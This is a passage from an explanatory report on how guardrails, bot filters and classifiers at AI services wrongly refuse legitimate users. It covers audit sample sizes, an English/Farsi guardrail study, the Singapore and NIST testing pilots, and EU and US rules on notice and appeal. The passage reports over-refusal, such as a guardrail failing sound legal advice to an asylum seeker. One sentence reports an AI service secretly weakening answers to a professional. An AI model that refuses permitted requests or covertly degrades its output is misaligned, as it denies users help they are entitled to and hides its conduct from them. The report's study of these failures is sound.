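The audit would have needed about 270 safe clips from each group, or closer to 300 with Fisher's test, which is more cautious. It had 46 from one group and 12 from the other. Only 12 of the 74 clips with no detected language were safe, so at that rate the audit would have had to collect roughly 1,700 such clips to find 270 safe ones. An operator that writes its own test requests can avoid this by making them all legitimate.

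Detecting a smaller difference in pass rates between groups takes a much larger sample. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 430 requests per group, while distinguishing 95% from 92.5% takes nearly 1,500.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but requests from the same person often aren't. A blind person who can't solve a CAPTCHA will fail it every time. With *m* requests per person, the effective sample size is the total number of requests divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 43 people send ten requests each and *r* is 0.3, their 430 requests give about as much information as 116 independent ones. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than asking the same people for more requests.

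Some groups will always be too small for a precise estimate. If none of 30 deaf-blind testers fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The operator should report that range instead of writing that it found no problem. Watching where people get stuck may be more useful than a percentage for these groups, because one person trapped in a login loop is enough to show that the loop exists.

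### Guardrails in English and Farsi

A gate can also give different verdicts on the same text for reasons unrelated to the user. Mozilla.ai measured this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered each version, giving 180 answers. Three guardrails then judged every answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi.

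A reliable guardrail would reach the same verdict both times, because neither the answer nor the meaning of the policy had changed. Two of the guardrails gave scores on a five-point scale, and the team counted their verdicts as different if the scores were at least two points apart. The third used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave only a pass or a fail.

| Guardrail | Different verdicts, out of 180 | Compared with a human reviewer |
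|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 3 | 0.4 to 1.2 points more lenient |
| Glider | 78 | 0.5 to 1.8 points stricter |
| GPT-5-nano | 27 (average of three runs) | Failed 29 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one; the reviewer failed 7 |

FlowJudge looks the most consistent, but the team warns that this may just reflect its leniency. For every model, its judgments also differed more from the human reviewer's on Farsi answers than on English ones.

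With the English policy, GPT-5-nano failed 18 English answers and 11 Farsi ones. With the Farsi policy, it failed 7 English answers and 13 Farsi ones. Translating a policy could therefore change which users a gate affects most.

In one case, a person asked in Farsi whether they could resist a demand from Croatian authorities to unlock their phone, and mentioned that they were thinking of buying a new one. GPT-5-nano failed the model's answer for describing ways to evade law enforcement. The team found that GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the user's question with the model's answer, especially in Farsi. This mistake could keep a person from getting sound legal advice because of something they mentioned in their question.

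These guardrails judged answers, not requests, so the figures aren't false positive rates for a classifier that screens requests. The sample was small, one of the researchers did all the human scoring, and FlowJudge and Glider ran only once each. But the method takes few resources, and an operator could use it on an input guardrail by changing only the language of the policy, then only the language of the request.

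*From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a conference session in June 2026 where 35 participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The team thought guardrails might do better if they could look up facts, such as whether a law was still in force. The verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. In one case, search exposed a factual error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. Verdicts that agree can still both be wrong, and the session didn't test whether search makes English and Farsi results more consistent.

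### Programmes that test whole applications

Singapore has gone further than most governments in testing finished applications. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media development authority, began a pilot that matched organisations that had built AI applications with outside testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an application had to be live or about to go live, and the testers had to examine the application, not just the model inside it.

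Seventeen organisations and 16 testing firms took part in the pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, most of the organisations were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for the particular use, and content safety. A brochure from the AI Verify Foundation (2025) also lists unfair bias among the five risks that participants tested most. The pilot's main recommendations included testing intermediate points in an application as well as its final output, which helps testers find the cause of a failure.

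Twelve of the pilot's 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and five were for customers or the public. Staff tools rarely need to filter strangers, so the pilot probably taught its participants little about bot filters or age checks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the voluntary guidelines that followed covered four risks at the consultation stage: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. They did not cover the risk of wrongly turning away a legitimate user. The programme has continued since July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which is an obvious place to add that risk.

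The US standards agency NIST ran a smaller pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their rules, and with people using them normally.

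ARIA counts a guardrail as violated if the application releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so an application can't get a perfect score by refusing everything (NIST, 2025). Other tests of guardrails should copy this rule. NIST's annotators found violations in 49 of 267 calibrated judgements, but the published count combines both kinds of violation, so it doesn't give a false positive rate.

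The pilot also shows how much a result can depend on the kind of test. These are NIST's example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Deliberate attacks | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another because each did a different task. But even a single application could look better or worse with fixed prompts than in normal use. One of the meal planner's fixed prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which probably few users would request.

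NIST reached the applications through a developer interface, so ARIA didn't test any checks on their public websites. According to a NIST design document, field tests can reveal how often an application helps or harms people, and which people it affects. But the example scores are divided by application and type of test, not by group. A later round could fill both gaps by recruiting testers from groups that gates tend to misjudge and having them use the public websites.

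### Objections to testing gates

Many services don't know their users' race, disability or first language, and asking everybody would be intrusive. A test with recruited volunteers avoids most of this problem, because only the volunteers have to describe themselves. Some useful labels may already exist. MTikGuard detected each clip's language and then discarded the result, so Subasi and Chudziak only had to save it. They chose not to guess the creators' demographic groups, because such guesses can be biased. They also kept the clips with no detected language as a separate group, since dropping them could have hidden a problem.

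Volunteers may differ from the people a service fails most. Somebody who gave up on voice assistants years ago is unlikely to sign up to test one, and she won't appear in the service's logs. An operator can look for missing groups by comparing its users with the population it is meant to serve. Suppose 20% of the farmers in a region mainly speak Maithili, but only 2% of a service's users do. The operator could then recruit Maithili-speaking testers through farmers' groups or a phone line that doesn't depend on the software. The gap doesn't prove that a gate turned these farmers away, since they may never have heard of the service.

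Publishing detailed results could help people get past a gate. This is a serious concern for misuse classifiers, because attackers could use a list of requests that narrowly passed as a guide. Pass rates for harmless requests, broken down by group, reveal much less. Anyone with an account can already estimate some of these rates by sending harmless questions and counting the refusals. An operator could publish the rates and show the individual requests only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The concern hardly applies to speech recognizers, because knowing that one mistranscribes Nigerian accents would be of little use to an attacker.

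The hardest practical problem may be that several companies own the gates. A bot filter can come from one supplier, speech recognition from another and the core model from a third, and each supplier may report good results for its own part. None of them can measure the end-to-end success rate, so the operator that joined the parts has to do it. The operator can do this without access to a supplier's code by comparing what it sent with what came back. But it needs to know when a gate stopped a request, which version of the gate stopped it and when that version changes, and it should ask for this information before signing the contract.

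Some suppliers will refuse, in which case the operator can send the same recordings or text to a competitor and compare the losses. Mozilla.ai's free any-guardrail software makes this easier by letting a developer switch between guardrails without rewriting the application. Bot filters and identity checks are harder to swap, so the operator may have to judge them by what happens to its volunteers at the public entrance.

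## Notice, appeal and legal duties

Testing can lead an operator to repair a gate, but the repair comes too late for people the gate has already turned away. They need to know which gate stopped their request and why. They also need another way to reach the model that doesn't depend on the ability or document they lack.

### One refusal with and without a remedy

Suppose a city runs a voice assistant for benefits. A tenant whose speech is slurred after a stroke gets a letter telling her to confirm her rent within 14 days or lose her housing benefit. When she asks the assistant what to send, a check on the recording wrongly classifies her voice as noise and discards the clip.

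If she has no remedy, her screen shows "Something went wrong. Please try again." She tries six times over two days and blames her phone. The help page gives a number to call, but the phone line uses the same speech software. The deadline passes and her benefit stops, and the city's logs contain her six unusable recordings but no complaint.

With a remedy, the app explains that the software couldn't make out her recording and that this has nothing to do with her question or her entitlement. It offers her a typed form or a call from staff. Typing is hard for her too, so she picks the call. Her reference number proves she first tried on the third day, and the city accepts that as meeting the deadline.

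A vague error message would have told her that something failed, but she might then have reworded a question that no software had understood, or bought a new phone. Even a perfect explanation would not have saved her benefit, so the other way in matters most. Services often offer alternatives that fail for the same reason as the original:

| The gate requires | Alternative with the same problem | Alternative without it |
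|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | A phone line with the same recognizer | A typed form or a call from staff |
| A passport | A video call where she must hold up her passport | Staff who accept other records |
| Sight | Another picture puzzle | A sign-in that works with a screen reader |
| A supported language | A help page in English | An interpreter |

### The EU Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A host must give reasons when it restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the host's terms. These restrictions include demoting an item and suspending part of a service, according to the article's text as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The host does not have to give reasons if it has no electronic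 contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the reasons should help users understand a decision and potentially challenge it.

This clearly covers a toxicity screen that removes a post from a forum. It doesn't cover a bot filter that blocks an anonymous visitor, or a speech recognizer that garbles a question, because neither involves a judgement that the person's content broke a rule. It probably doesn't cover age prediction either, since that depends on who the user seems to be. The Act is also aimed at services normally provided for payment, so it probably wouldn't help the tenant.

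The law is unsettled on whether Article 17 covers a private question to a chatbot. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and custom chatbots for its users. One could reply that people send a prompt to get an answer, and that storing it is a side effect. But users return to their saved ChatGPT conversations, which strengthens the argument for hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge, however, that scholars haven't agreed how to classify even ordinary search engines.

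If they are right, OpenAI would owe a user reasons for blocking her prompt, but not necessarily an appeal. The Act's rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies cover only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services covered and tells users they can challenge "certain moderation decisions", without specifying which.

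On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. This widens OpenAI's duties, and the company has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including risks to minors and fundamental rights. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

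The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The assessment could then cover the age and misuse classifiers, and approved researchers could request data on their errors. Neither the assessment nor the researchers' access would give individual users the reasons for a classifier's decision about them.

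### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when software alone uses personal data to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

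An identity check that locks a blind man out of his benefits account could well qualify, and so could a misuse classifier that closes an account somebody needs for work. A single CAPTCHA or blocked question probably isn't significant enough. The tenant's case is arguable. Losing her benefit is significant, but the city could reply that the software only discarded a recording, and that the city itself stopped the benefit because she missed a deadline. A wrong transcript is even harder to describe as a decision.

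In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. An outside supplier's age or bot score might also count, though this is an argument by analogy.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile operator that refused someone a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

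In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a case in which the social network X had made a user's account harder to find without telling him. The court found that X owed him reasons under the DSA and, in a separate judgment, that the automated restriction fell under Article 22 of the GDPR. These were first-instance judgments about a social network, but somebody could make a similar argument against an AI service that secretly weakened the answers it gave a professional, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5.

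Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April the country chairing the member states' talks proposed a compromise that would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would still make the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company automate a decision even if an employee could have made it.

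The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks couldn't begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law replaces it.

### The European Accessibility Act

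Since 28 June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required companies to make certain consumer products and services accessible to disabled people. The services include banking, e-books and e-commerce (websites and apps where consumers can make a contract). The parts that people must be able to perceive and operate include identification and security functions.

A CAPTCHA on a chatbot's subscription checkout page and a selfie check in a bank's app therefore plausibly fall under the Act. It is less clear whether the chatbot still counts as e-commerce after the customer has paid for it. Very small service companies are exempt, and larger ones can argue that a change would be a disproportionate burden.

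This Act mostly doesn't apply to the tenant's city, because a separate EU directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies. Neither law helps someone whose only difficulty with a classifier comes from a regional accent, a shared network address or a job in virology.

### US disability law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule that makes their websites and apps follow version 2.1, level AA, of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C's technical standard. The first deadline was to be 24 April 2026. Four days before it, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments another year:

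| Who must comply | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026) reports that the new dates still stood in late November. The rule also covers websites and apps that a government provides through a contractor, so it still applies when a city buys its sign-in page from another company. Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities’ Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* describes the exceptions as narrow.

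Following WCAG 2.1 doesn't guarantee that everyone can get in. The standard allows a CAPTCHA that comes in versions for different senses, such as pictures and sound, but a deaf-blind person may be unable to use either. WCAG 2.2 restricts puzzles and memory tests at sign-in, but the rule doesn't require this newer version.

The standard also does little about a recognizer that can't understand slurred speech. An American tenant would have a better argument under Title II's general duty to give disabled people access. That duty already applies, and *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for government lawyers, stresses that moving the deadlines didn't change it.

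Organisations that receive money from the US health department (HHS) have similar web duties under another law. When the Department of Justice moved its dates in April, the HHS deadlines were still May 2026 or May 2027, depending on an organisation's size, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*. The Rehabilitation Act, not Title II, covers federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration.

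The law is much less settled for private companies. Title III of the ADA covers businesses open to the public, but the Department of Justice has no equivalent web rule for them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats such a rule as a future possibility. Courts disagree about whether Title III covers a business that has a website but no physical premises, as is the case with most chatbots. After reviewing three web accessibility rulings, Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, concluded that the outcome depends on where the case is filed.

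### How often people appeal and win

There is little public evidence on appeals against gates at AI services. OpenAI's numbers for appeals and successful appeals are in separate data files, not in its cover letter. According to the letter, OpenAI records warnings as suspensions, so dividing appeals by suspensions would underestimate how often suspended users appeal.

The figures from social media are better. Appeals Centre Europe is a Dublin body that hears disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. Irish Legal News' *Social media platforms failing to co-operate with dispute settlement body* reports that it received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, about 3,300 of them within its remit. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* gives 24,000 disputes for the year to March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its remit. The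 two periods overlap. Both totals are tiny compared with the platforms' hundreds of millions of users.

By its first report, Appeals Centre Europe had made more than 1,500 decisions and found for the user in over three-quarters of them, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* shows that some of these users won by default because the platform didn't send the content.

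Suppose users won 1,125 of 1,500 cases, 600 of them by default. They would then have won 525, or 58%, of the 900 cases where the centre could examine the content. Some of the disputes also concerned posts that a platform had left up, and winning one of those doesn't show that a filter was too strict.

Even 58% wouldn't be the platforms' error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a high win rate can exist alongside a low rate of error. A low number of appeals can equally exist alongside a great many errors. In this invented example, a gate wrongly refuses three times as many people from group B as from group A:

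| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 200 | 600 |
| Realise that they were refused | 160 | 240 |
| Also know how to appeal | 80 | 60 |
| Appeal | 40 | 15 |

The operator receives far more appeals from A, and might conclude that the classifier treats B better. If it stopped telling people about refusals, appeals would fall further and its record would seem to improve. B could plausibly send fewer appeals without being treated better, because the same barrier can block both the request and the appeal. Someone who can't pass a CAPTCHA may meet another one on the complaint form.

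Reviewers also need access to the content they are judging. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms can't or won't supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. A voice service that deletes rejected recordings couldn't supply them either. It could protect privacy and still allow an appeal by keeping the recording on the user's phone for a few days, so that she can choose to send it.

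### Costs under heavy abuse

The classifier in the earlier example stops 490 legitimate and 180 abusive requests a day. If an employee spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 56 hours, or a full working day for seven people. Reviewing only appeals would take less time. If a tenth of the legitimate users and half of the abusers appealed, there would be 139 appeals and under 12 hours of work. Most of that time would go to abusers, however, and a script that filed thousands of appeals would leave legitimate users waiting much longer for a review. Limiting each refusal to one appeal would help, as long as users didn't have to get past the same classifier to file it.

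Giving people another way to ask their question is often cheaper than handling an appeal, because nobody has to decide whether the classifier was wrong. If the tenant can type her question, the city doesn't need an employee to listen to her recording. The city does have to pay for staff to help people who need to deal with a person, but it would probably have paid for a call centre anyway.

Notices are easy to send, but they can help attackers. That risk differs so much between classifiers that a single policy makes little sense. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a recording was too noisy, so a city can explain that rejection in full. The operator of a misuse classifier can tell a biologist that the classifier stopped her request under the biology rules, without revealing the score or the phrase that triggered it. She would then know to apply for verified access instead of repeatedly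 rewriting her question. A bot filter that challenges billions of visitors can't offer each of them a human reviewer, but its block page can show a reference number and a contact route that doesn't go through the filter.

Operators can also review a random sample of refusals, provided that the gate kept enough of each request for somebody to judge. The sample includes people who never complained, and abusers can't flood it with appeals. If reviewers judged 30 of 200 sampled refusals to be wrong, the operator could estimate that between about 11% and 21% of all its refusals were mistakes. At five minutes each, the 200 reviews would take about 17 hours.
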